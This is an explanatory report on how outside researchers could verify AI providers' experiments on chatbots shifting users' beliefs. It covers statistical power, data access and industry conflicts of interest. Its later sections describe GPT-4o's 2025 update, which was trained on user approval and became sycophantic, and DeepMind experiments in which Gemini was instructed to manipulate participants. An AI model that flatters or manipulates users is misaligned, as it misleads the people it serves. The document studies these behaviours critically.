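# Independent researcher access to AI providers' data on how chatbots change beliefs

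## What a provider's belief experiment records and what an outsider must see to check it

Chatbots can change what their users believe, both through the facts they give and through how they present them. The company that operates a chatbot and holds its usage records is its provider, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini. Providers are unusually well placed to measure these changes because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and compare the groups afterwards. The comparison estimates a belief effect, which is the average change in what people believe or favour that comes from using a chatbot, or from using one version rather than another. Outside researchers can rarely run the same comparison on a similar scale. To check a provider's result, they need some of the provider's data, and how much they need depends on which mistakes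 they want to rule out.

### Holding back a new tone

A hypothetical provider has written a new default tone for its chatbot, warmer than the old one and quicker to agree with the user. Real providers also change their chatbots' tone. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT's free tier on 29 October 2026 to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Citing the AI news site Mixed, Infobae adds that OpenAI's note contained no comparative results on the reduction in flattery.

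Two studies give some reason to expect a chatbot's tone to affect users' beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices rated their confidence in a set of statements before and after working with a chatbot. The less sycophantic of the two chatbots tested, which flattered and agreed with users less, changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in *Science* whose 2,400 participants preferred flattering replies and became more convinced they were right.

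The invented provider gives the new tone to almost everyone but keeps a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old one. This is a kind of A/B test, which *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) defines as randomly allocating user traffic to a control or a treatment and comparing the outcomes. Because chance decides who gets which tone, the groups should not differ systematically in anything else, so a later difference in beliefs is probably due to the tone. A staged release lacks this random assignment. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that when OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in late 2026, it started with a small group of Pro subscribers. Paying subscribers differ from other users in many ways besides the version they see.

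Randomised tests are routine in the industry. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes chatbot engineers as constantly running some version of randomised controlled trials. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the purchase of Statsig, whose A/B-testing software OpenAI already used. Statsig's public manual page *Holdouts* gives an idea of the usual size and length of such tests, though OpenAI's internal practice may differ. It recommends keeping 1% to 2% of users off new features for three to six months and comparing them with an equally large sample of the other users. It also separates a global holdout, which keeps people off every feature launched after it began, from a selected holdout, which covers only the features on a list. The tone experiment needs a selected holdout, because under a global one the tone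 would be one difference among dozens.

### From the assignment record to a difference in means

The assignment record is the provider's log of which group each user was assigned to and when. In the tables that Statsig's *Data Warehouse Exports* lists, each row holds a user identifier, the experiment's name, the user's group and the time of first exposure. Exposure has its own column because the new tone cannot have changed the mind of a user who was assigned to it but never opened the chatbot. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), on the online marketplace eBay, similarly counts an assigned user as "triggered" only once that person visits the application.

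An outsider also needs the conversation log, to check that each group in the tone experiment received the tone listed in the assignment record. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes chat logs as the user's messages and the system's responses. Metadata such as timestamps, session identifiers and the system's version can accompany them.

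Neither record shows what users believe. Statsig's table of events has columns for the user, the time, the event's name and its value. A company could store a survey answer there, but only if it had asked users the question. Providers ordinarily track other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that its small A/B tests looked at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT, did well on those measures. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The tests had measured whether people liked the replies, which doesn't show whether the replies misled them.

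So the provider needs another way to measure beliefs, and the obvious one is to ask users. It shows a random sample from each group a statement, such as "Nuclear power is safe", with a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Many people will ignore the request, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The chatbot's tone may also affect who answers, since users who enjoy a chatbot may be more willing to fill in its maker's survey. The answers also depend on the statement's wording, the choice of topic and how long ago the user last discussed that topic.

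The alternative is to infer beliefs from what users type, usually with a second language model as the classifier. This avoids the survey, but a transcript is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment. Someone reading the log can't tell whether the email is a phishing scam or an awkward message to an associate. Similarly, a user who asks for arguments for nuclear power may be an opponent preparing for a debate. If the classifier correctly labels 90% of believers and 90% of non-believers in both groups, the measured difference in the share of believers will be a fifth smaller than the true difference. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can produce a difference where none exists. A change in the chatbot's tone could well make the error rates differ, because users may reply more warmly to a warm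 chatbot and the classifier may mistake politeness for agreement. Also, not all users bring up the subject, and the tone may affect which ones do.

Suppose the provider chooses the survey. It uses each user's identifier to match their answer to the assignment record, then subtracts the holdout group's average from the new-tone group's. The holdout averages 54.0 and the new-tone group 54.5, so the estimated effect on belief is half a point. Outsiders face the separate problem of matching these records without exposing conversations.

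Comparing only the average answers can miss an effect. A chatbot that agrees with everybody might push supporters of nuclear power up the scale and opponents down it by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. The *Science* finding that flattered people grew surer of being right makes this plausible, so a careful study would also compare how spread out the answers are.

### How many answers half a point requires

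Whether the provider can tell half a point from chance depends on how much answers vary and how many it collects. Zhou and colleagues give the standard formula for two groups of equal size. With the usual settings it reads:

n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of answers in each arm (group) of the experiment, σ is the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread around the average), and δ is the difference that the test should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists, at 80%. For σ = 25 and δ = 0.5, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 0.25, or 39,200 answers per arm and 78,400 in all. If one in twenty invited users responds, the provider has to invite 784,000 people per arm.

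A σ of 25 is a reasonable assumption. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested a warning display against a manipulative chatbot, reported standard deviations of 25.0 and 22.6 on a 0–100 scale, although these are for the change in each person's belief rather than its level. The choice of δ matters more, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The provider would need 156,800 answers per arm to detect an effect of a quarter of a point. Where no earlier experiments offer guidance, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) advises using the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which the study's designer has to decide by judging the consequences.

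Academic studies measure much larger effects. *Just the Facts* (2026), on chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, compared a full dialogue with a single message and had 80% power to detect a difference of about 4.6 points. Detecting half a point with the same design would require roughly 85 times as many participants. The half-point effect in the worked example is 0.02 standard deviations. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) found that a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true items from false by about 0.1 standard deviations across three countries, which is five times as large.

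A study too small for its question usually finds no statistically significant effect, but this null result doesn't prove that there is no effect. With 392 answers per arm, enough to detect a five-point effect, the provider would detect a true half-point effect in only about 6% of attempts, so an interested party can get a null result just by surveying too few people. An honest summary of such a study would report its confidence interval, which would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate.

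A half-point shift matters mainly because it could affect so many people. OpenAI has told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report of December 2026. If answers follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25, a half-point shift moves about 0.8% of people from below 50 to above it. For 1.2 billion users, that is nearly ten million people. This figure is only an illustration, since it assumes that the tone reaches every user and affects this one belief equally in all of them. The same average could also come from 1% of users moving 50 points each while everyone else's belief stays the same, which would be a very different outcome for society.

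A shift of this size isn't visible in any single conversation. In a random pair of users, one from each group, the user with the new tone gives the higher answer about 50.6% of the time. Nobody can observe the same user under both tones at once, so when someone warms to nuclear power in a transcript, a reader can't tell where that person would have ended up with the old tone.

### Four levels of checking

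An outsider who doubts the provider's half-point result, or its null result, can check it at four levels, each requiring more from the provider than the last.

| Level | What the outsider does | What this requires | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the provider's report | Sample sizes, averages, spread of answers, question wording | Too few answers; a null result passed off as proof of no effect; a claim wider than the question |
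| 2 | Recomputes the result from user-level data | Assignment record joined to survey answers, with non-respondents included | Wrong calculations; missing users; faulty randomisation; results that hinge on one choice of analysis |
| 3 | Measures beliefs anew among the assigned users | Assignment record and a way to survey those users while the groups still differ | Leading questions; badly chosen topics; poor timing of the survey |
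| 4 | Sets the design of the experiment | Control over versions, users, duration and outcomes before the start, and user-level data afterwards | A comparison too weak, too short or confined to the wrong users |

Level 1 is fairly useful if the report includes the basic figures. A reader who knows n and σ can rearrange the formula, an option *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) mentions, to work out how large an effect the study was likely to detect. But the reader has to trust the figures. Nicholas warns that company reports on usage can be opaque about their methods and that companies may slant them to suit their own interests.

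At level 2, the outsider can check whether people are missing from either group. Suppose equal numbers should have answered, but 39,200 answers came from the holdout and only 38,400 from the new-tone group. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a thousand. Engineers call such a gap a sample ratio mismatch, and *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment and lost telemetry (usage data that never arrived) among its causes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) adds that assignment systems grow more complex, and so more prone to bugs, as a company runs more experiments at once. In a survey, the cause may be that one group was less willing to answer. If the 800 missing people would have answered 25 points below the rest of their group, their absence raises that group's average by half a point, which is as large as the whole reported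 effect.

If a report gave both counts, any reader could see the gap, but they would need user-level data to find out who is missing and how much the result depends on them. *Just the Facts*, for example, reports a further analysis that adds back the 26 participants who dropped out after starting the chat and assumes their beliefs had not changed.

With user-level data, an outsider can also check whether the analyst counted people or conversations. Several conversations with one user are not independent evidence. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the required sample was about 3,986 sessions, but a calculation that ignored this dependence gave 1,440. A provider that inferred beliefs from text and treated every chat as a separate person would likewise overstate its precision.

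Recomputing the results cannot establish that the data are complete. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, points out that researchers in partnerships with AI companies have to trust that the data they receive are "accurate and whole". Data can be missing without bad faith, as in Statsig's daily export, which by default omits any group with 0% or 100% of an experiment's traffic. Recomputation also cannot correct a measurement based on a bad question.

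At Level 3, the outsider writes new survey questions, perhaps on vaccines or immigration where the provider asked only about nuclear power, and puts them to the same randomly assigned users. This must happen before the provider ends the holdout, which Statsig recommends doing after three to six months. After that, everyone has the new tone, and a survey can detect only differences that have outlasted the change. An outsider who first learns of the experiment from a report published a year later is therefore too late to run this check.

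No survey can repair faults in the experiment's design. The two tones may have been nearly identical, or the provider may have tested them for a week on users who mostly write code. Only someone with a say in the design, at level 4, can prevent such faults. Even then, the provider's engineers run the assignment system, so the outsider still needs the assignment record to confirm that they followed the design.

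## Why a provider is not a neutral judge of its own belief experiments

The provider in the tone experiment decides everything from the wording of the survey to the date the holdout ends, and whether to share the result with anyone outside. It also has a financial and legal stake in that result. This doesn't show that its findings are wrong, but a reader who is told "we found no significant effect on users' beliefs" needs to know how the provider made its decisions, because some combinations of them would produce that finding almost regardless of how the tone affects people.

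### What a provider stands to lose

A provider's most direct interest is revenue. It earns more when more people use its chatbot and keep paying for it, and participants in the *Science* study preferred flattering replies. Evidence that the warm tone misleads people would therefore count against a version that users like. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies which choose updates by A/B test will optimise their chatbots for keeping users, whether or not anyone intends this. The post reasons from incentives and offers no measurements, but OpenAI's experience with GPT‑4o gives its argument some support.

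A provider's second interest is in avoiding regulation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that evidence of harm can lead to rules that reduce an industry's profits. In technology, the companies that might face such rules also generate and control the data that regulators would need. The article, which covers AI companies as well as social media and search engines, adds that these companies have no obligation to share internal research and that their scientists generally need approval to publish.

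Litigation can affect whether a company does the research at all. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A provider that measures a harmful belief effect creates a document that a plaintiff may later use against it, a risk it can avoid by not doing the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an allegation of this kind, in which four Meta staff members told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality devices, to avoid regulatory trouble. The four also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

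A provider has good reason to investigate privately whether its chatbot misleads people, because it can then fix any problem before it becomes a scandal. It has weaker reasons to publish what it finds.

### Why a null result is easy to get

A drug maker has to show that its drug works. If its trial is too small, it will probably miss a real benefit and fail to win approval, so it has an incentive to recruit enough patients. By contrast, a provider testing whether its chatbot shifts beliefs usually benefits from a null result, which lets it keep the product as it is. A weak study will usually produce that result without anyone falsifying anything.

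Suppose the warm tone really does raise the average answer by half a point, with a standard deviation of 25 as before. The provider collects 5,000 answers per arm, which sounds like a lot. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated difference typically strays from the true one by chance, is:

SE = √(2σ²/n) = √(2 × 625 / 5,000) = 0.5

At the usual 5% level, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.98 points. The estimates scatter around the true value of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so only about 17% of studies will find a significant effect. To raise this power to 80%, the provider needs nearly eight times as many answers, by the sample-size formula in the previous section.

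The one study in six that does reach significance overstates the true effect, on average by a factor of about two and a half, because its estimate has to exceed 0.98 points to be significant. A literature made up only of significant results would therefore exaggerate the danger.

Readers could see the weakness in the confidence interval. With an estimate of 0.3 points, for example, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.3, so it would not rule out a half-point shift.

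A provider's preferred result depends on what the experiment tests. If it advertises a feature that corrects false beliefs, it wants to find an effect, just as a drug maker wants to find a benefit but no side effects. A neutral judge would hold evidence of benefit and evidence of harm to the same standard. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example in which Meta did not do this in its published work. In internal research on well-being benefits, researchers counted any result with p < 0.1 as significant. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. In collaborations on Facebook's effects in the 2020 US election, researchers instead corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076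 after it, and reported no significant effect. Both p-values are below the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being research.

The correction was good practice, since a study that tests many outcomes will find some "effects" by luck. A difference between two sets of studies also doesn't show that anyone chose the standards to suit the answer. But corrections make real effects harder to detect. If the provider asks about ten statements and divides the 5% threshold by ten, its chance of detecting a half-point shift on any given statement falls from 17% to about 3.5%.

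### Decisions that can change the answer

A provider can weaken a study before the statistical analysis begins. It might ask about nuclear power, on which the chatbot's tone may have little influence, when the greater risk is that users become surer of whatever they already think. Or it might choose an outcome that captures only part of what happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by X, then called Twitter, of whether crowd-written fact-checking notes slow the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured the drop in engagement after a note appeared, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Counting all of it would have led to a very different conclusion.

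A short experiment can miss a gradual change in beliefs. Suppose the chatbot's tone shifts beliefs steadily, by half a point over ten weeks, and the provider surveys 5,000 people per arm after two weeks. The effect would then be a tenth of a point, and about 5.5% of such studies would find a statistically significant effect. If the tone had no effect, 5% would still find one, so the two-week study can barely distinguish a harmful tone from a harmless one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise the same concern about experiments in which people take a short break from social media, since harms that build up over years may not disappear in a few weeks.

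The half-point average may come entirely from one user in ten moving by five points, perhaps those who ask for advice every day. If the provider analyzed the 500 such users in each arm separately, it would detect their shift about 88% of the time, compared with about 17% for the average over all users. But it would have to know which users to look at, and an analyst who searches enough subgroups will eventually find a false effect.

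The provider also decides when to stop an experiment. A pilot with 1,000 answers per arm has only about a 7% chance of detecting the half-point shift, so a team that continues only if its pilot finds an effect will rarely continue. A team that finds an unwelcome effect might also look harder for flaws in the method than one that finds nothing.

Finally, the provider can run several studies and choose which to release. If it runs three with 5,000 answers per arm, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will give a null result it can publish, even though the effect is real. Outsiders could pool the studies only if they had all of them, and eight would give about 80% power. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect this kind of selection in a paper by Facebook employees, which reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. They know of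 no published Facebook research on interventions that failed or backfired. They think it unlikely that this was the first intervention the company tried, but concede that outsiders cannot find out.

Each of these decisions can have an innocent explanation. Short tests are cheaper, and nobody publishes every pilot, so a reader who has only the final report can rarely tell whether a design was chosen to suit the provider. Pre-registration, which means publicly recording the hypotheses, outcome measures and analysis plan before the results are known, only partly solves this problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a company can try out designs in private and then register the one it already expects to give the answer it wants.

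### What happened in other industries

The best evidence of selective publication comes from medicine, because researchers there could obtain a list of the trials that companies had run. To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in journals.

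The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome, and three were published as recognisable failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% of all 74 trials by the FDA's judgement. The published data made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did. The researchers could not say whether companies had held back manuscripts or journals had rejected them.

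Some of the distortion came from switching outcomes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including the same 74. Ten negative trials were published as "positive" because the reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one, and only the FDA's files showed this.

The practice has since become less common. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that companies reported transparently had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers think that rules requiring companies to register trials and report results played a major role, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and publicity might have had much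 the same effect.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often (19% to 51%). They also did better at keeping participants and staff unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers found no difference on the other usual checks of study quality, such as randomisation and follow-up, so a reader who relied on these checks would not have spotted the bias.

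Most of this evidence concerns companies that wanted to find an effect. The Cochrane review's section on harms is closest to a provider's situation, because there a drug maker also hopes to find nothing. But the evidence in that section is limited. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a bias in either direction.

Research on food and mobile phones offers a closer comparison. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry found an unfavourable effect, while seven of the other 19 did.

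*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments on the effects of radiation from mobile phones, whose makers have an interest in finding none. Four of the 12 experiments funded only by the telecommunications industry (33%) reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public bodies or charities (82%). Small samples don't explain the gap, because the typical experiment had 20 to 25 participants regardless of who funded it. The choice of outcome might explain some of it. None of the industry-funded experiments tested cognitive function, and five measured hormone levels, which none of the publicly funded ones did.

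Huss and colleagues say they don't know which kind of funding gives the truer picture. The publicly funded experiments reported a median of ten outcomes each. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, an experiment has a 40% chance of at least one significant result, so some of the 82% may be false positives. *A scoping review and evidence map of radiofrequency field exposure and genotoxicity*, a more recent review, shows a similar gap. Among studies with industry or military links, about 30% of those on cells and 26% of those on living organisms reported significant DNA damage, against 74% of independent studies of both kinds. But higher-quality studies tended to find no effect, so the independent figure isn't necessarily right.

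### Project Mercury

Outsiders usually learn how a company handled unwelcome findings only if its internal documents come out. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* makes this point about cigarette companies. Millions of pages of their documents eventually became public. A few such documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, emerged in November 2025 through a lawsuit that US school districts brought against several social media companies.

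Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook. Internal documents stated that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

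Some employees disagreed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* quotes a researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another warned that suppressing the findings would be like what the tobacco industry did. Fast Company quotes the plaintiffs' claim that Meta never disclosed the results and "lied to Congress about what it knew".

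Meta denies the allegations and says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025). In posts quoted by Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone described the study as a pilot to see whether Meta could overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better simply because they know they have quit. He said the pilot failed to do so, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

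Both sides agree that Meta ran the study and then stopped it, but they disagree about why it stopped. Stone's objection is serious, because participants know they have quit Facebook. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues' point about short breaks also applies, and it suggests that a one-week study could equally understate the harm. The quoted messages come from Meta's own files, but the plaintiffs selected them, and much of the press coverage relies on a single Reuters report. Outsiders can't determine whether Meta would have found the same flaw disqualifying if people had felt worse without Facebook. If Meta had published the pilot with its caveats, other researchers could have judged the method for themselves.

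A provider testing a chatbot's tone would find it harder to use this defence, because its users don't have to give anything up or know which tone they are getting.

### Companies' ties to outside researchers

Handing the analysis to academics removes the conflict only if the academics have no industry ties of their own. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for such ties in 295 papers from seven leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. They counted a paper as tied if at least one author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties, but a reader could have found them in the published text of only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared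 no competing interests, 42% had ties.

A third of the academic editors also had industry ties, as did about 30% of the publicly named reviewers. Extrapolating from those reviewers, the researchers estimate that at most one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. The estimate is based on 82 named reviewers of 49 papers, and reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

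A tie to industry doesn't show that a paper's results are biased. The preprint counts a study of Facebook as tied even if the only link is one author's earlier paper with a Google employee, and it doesn't test whether tied papers reach conclusions friendlier to companies. It does find that tied papers were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. Companies may steer researchers towards their users' failings, or they may support people who already study those failings, and the preprint's analysis can't separate these explanations. A similar tilt in chatbot research would produce many studies of gullible users and few of chatbots' default tones.

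The researchers disclose that a centre to which two of them belong has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft, and that one of them was named on a Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it. They chose not to release their dataset because it would identify individuals, so readers can check their claims only at level 1, by reading the report.

### Departures from OpenAI's economics team

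The closest reports about a chatbot provider concern OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims by four anonymous sources that the company had become hesitant to publish work on AI's negative effects. The sources also said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he described in a farewell message a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

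OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope. It cites hiring a chief economist and research on AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects and says it supports independent inquiry.

These reports are weaker evidence than the documents about Project Mercury. Cunningham did leave OpenAI, and he now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But the account of why people left comes from anonymous sources and a farewell message they passed on. The published excerpts don't identify any study that OpenAI suppressed, and Cunningham co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT while he worked there. None of this evidence concerns belief experiments, but it does suggest that people inside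 the company thought publication depended on its interests.

### When approval was the measure

OpenAI itself described the main decisions behind the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025, so nobody has to guess at hidden motives. Its account shows why A/B tests of what users liked were almost bound to miss the problem.

The update had trained the model to increase a new score, or reward signal, based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give to replies. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then ran an A/B test that measured, among other things, whether users gave the new version a thumbs up, so it was judging the model partly on a measure it had just trained the model to improve.

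OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". In a shorter post about the same events, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

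OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how many users took part or how much they preferred the update. It also didn't report measuring anyone's beliefs, so the episode can't show that the flattery changed what people thought. It does show that a company can run a real randomised experiment, interpret it in good faith and still miss a harm because its routine measures track what is good for business. OpenAI did withdraw a version its test users had liked, explain its mistake in public and promise to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

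### How much a provider's null result is worth

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a result is false, or even that anyone tried to influence it. Providers sometimes publish unflattering figures. In a 2026 report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. These figures come from Anthropic's own automatic classifier and describe what Claude wrote, not what users came to believe.

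Outsiders have interests too. Journals and readers tend to prefer striking effects to null results. Huss and colleagues also raise the possibility that public bodies and charities may be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who might overestimate the effects of radiation. So distrusting a provider is no reason to believe the opposite of what it reports.

A better approach is to ask how likely the published result would have been if the effect were real. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the warm tone has a half-point effect and that it has none. A study with 5,000 answers per arm would produce a null result 83% of the time if the effect exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so a null result should lower the reader's estimate that the effect exists only from 50% to about 47%. With 39,200 answers per arm, a null result would occur only 20% of the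 time if the effect exists, and the estimate should fall to about 17%. If the provider ran three small studies and published one with a null result, the estimate should stay at almost exactly 50%, because at least one of the three would nearly always produce a null result whether or not the effect exists. The first two calculations need only the sample size and the spread of the answers, which a provider can print in its report. The third also needs the number of studies the provider ran, which outsiders cannot work out from the one it published.

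## What providers have published from their own studies

A provider could measure how its chatbot's tone affects beliefs by running the holdout experiment and surveying both groups. A brief search of research preprints found no provider that had published a randomised holdout measuring beliefs in a deployed chatbot's users, though such a study may exist on company websites or in the press, which the search didn't cover. The closest in-house studies each lack part of the experiment. Google DeepMind measured beliefs, but among people it had recruited. Anthropic examined ordinary users' conversations without asking what those users believed, and OpenAI graded its chatbot's replies without measuring their effect on anyone.

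### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could change people's minds when instructed to. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India) from crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. The experiments covered public policy, investments and dietary supplements.

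Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They were then randomly assigned to three equal groups. One group read flip cards that favoured one side. The other two chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In one of these groups, Gemini was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Everyone then gave their position again.

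The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People who started opposed to the side being argued "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or in agreement had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. On investments, 316 people in the manipulation group strengthened their belief and 328 did not, for odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. The odds ratio was 4.76, the largest in the study. But the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about 2.9 times as large in the manipulation group, at 49% compared with 17%.

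| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio, hidden goal vs cards (95% interval) | Odds ratio, told to manipulate vs cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Investments, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
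| Investments, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Supplements, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Supplements, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |

In the investment experiments, 62% of the manipulation group staked some of a bonus payment on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. This makes it less likely that people moved the slider only to please the researchers.

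In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) writes that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the cards did unusually well there, strengthening the beliefs of 58% of their readers on supplements and only 17% on investments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. Leaving the cards aside, the model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of more people on supplements (59%) than on investments (49%). Neither comparison isolates the model's full effect, because every participant saw one-sided arguments of some kind, and some might have changed their answers without any.

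The cut-offs also affect the results. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while someone who moves from 60 to 79 counts as unchanged. A half-point shift in everyone's answers, like the one in the tone experiment, would barely change the results. An outsider who had each person's two answers could calculate the average change in points instead.

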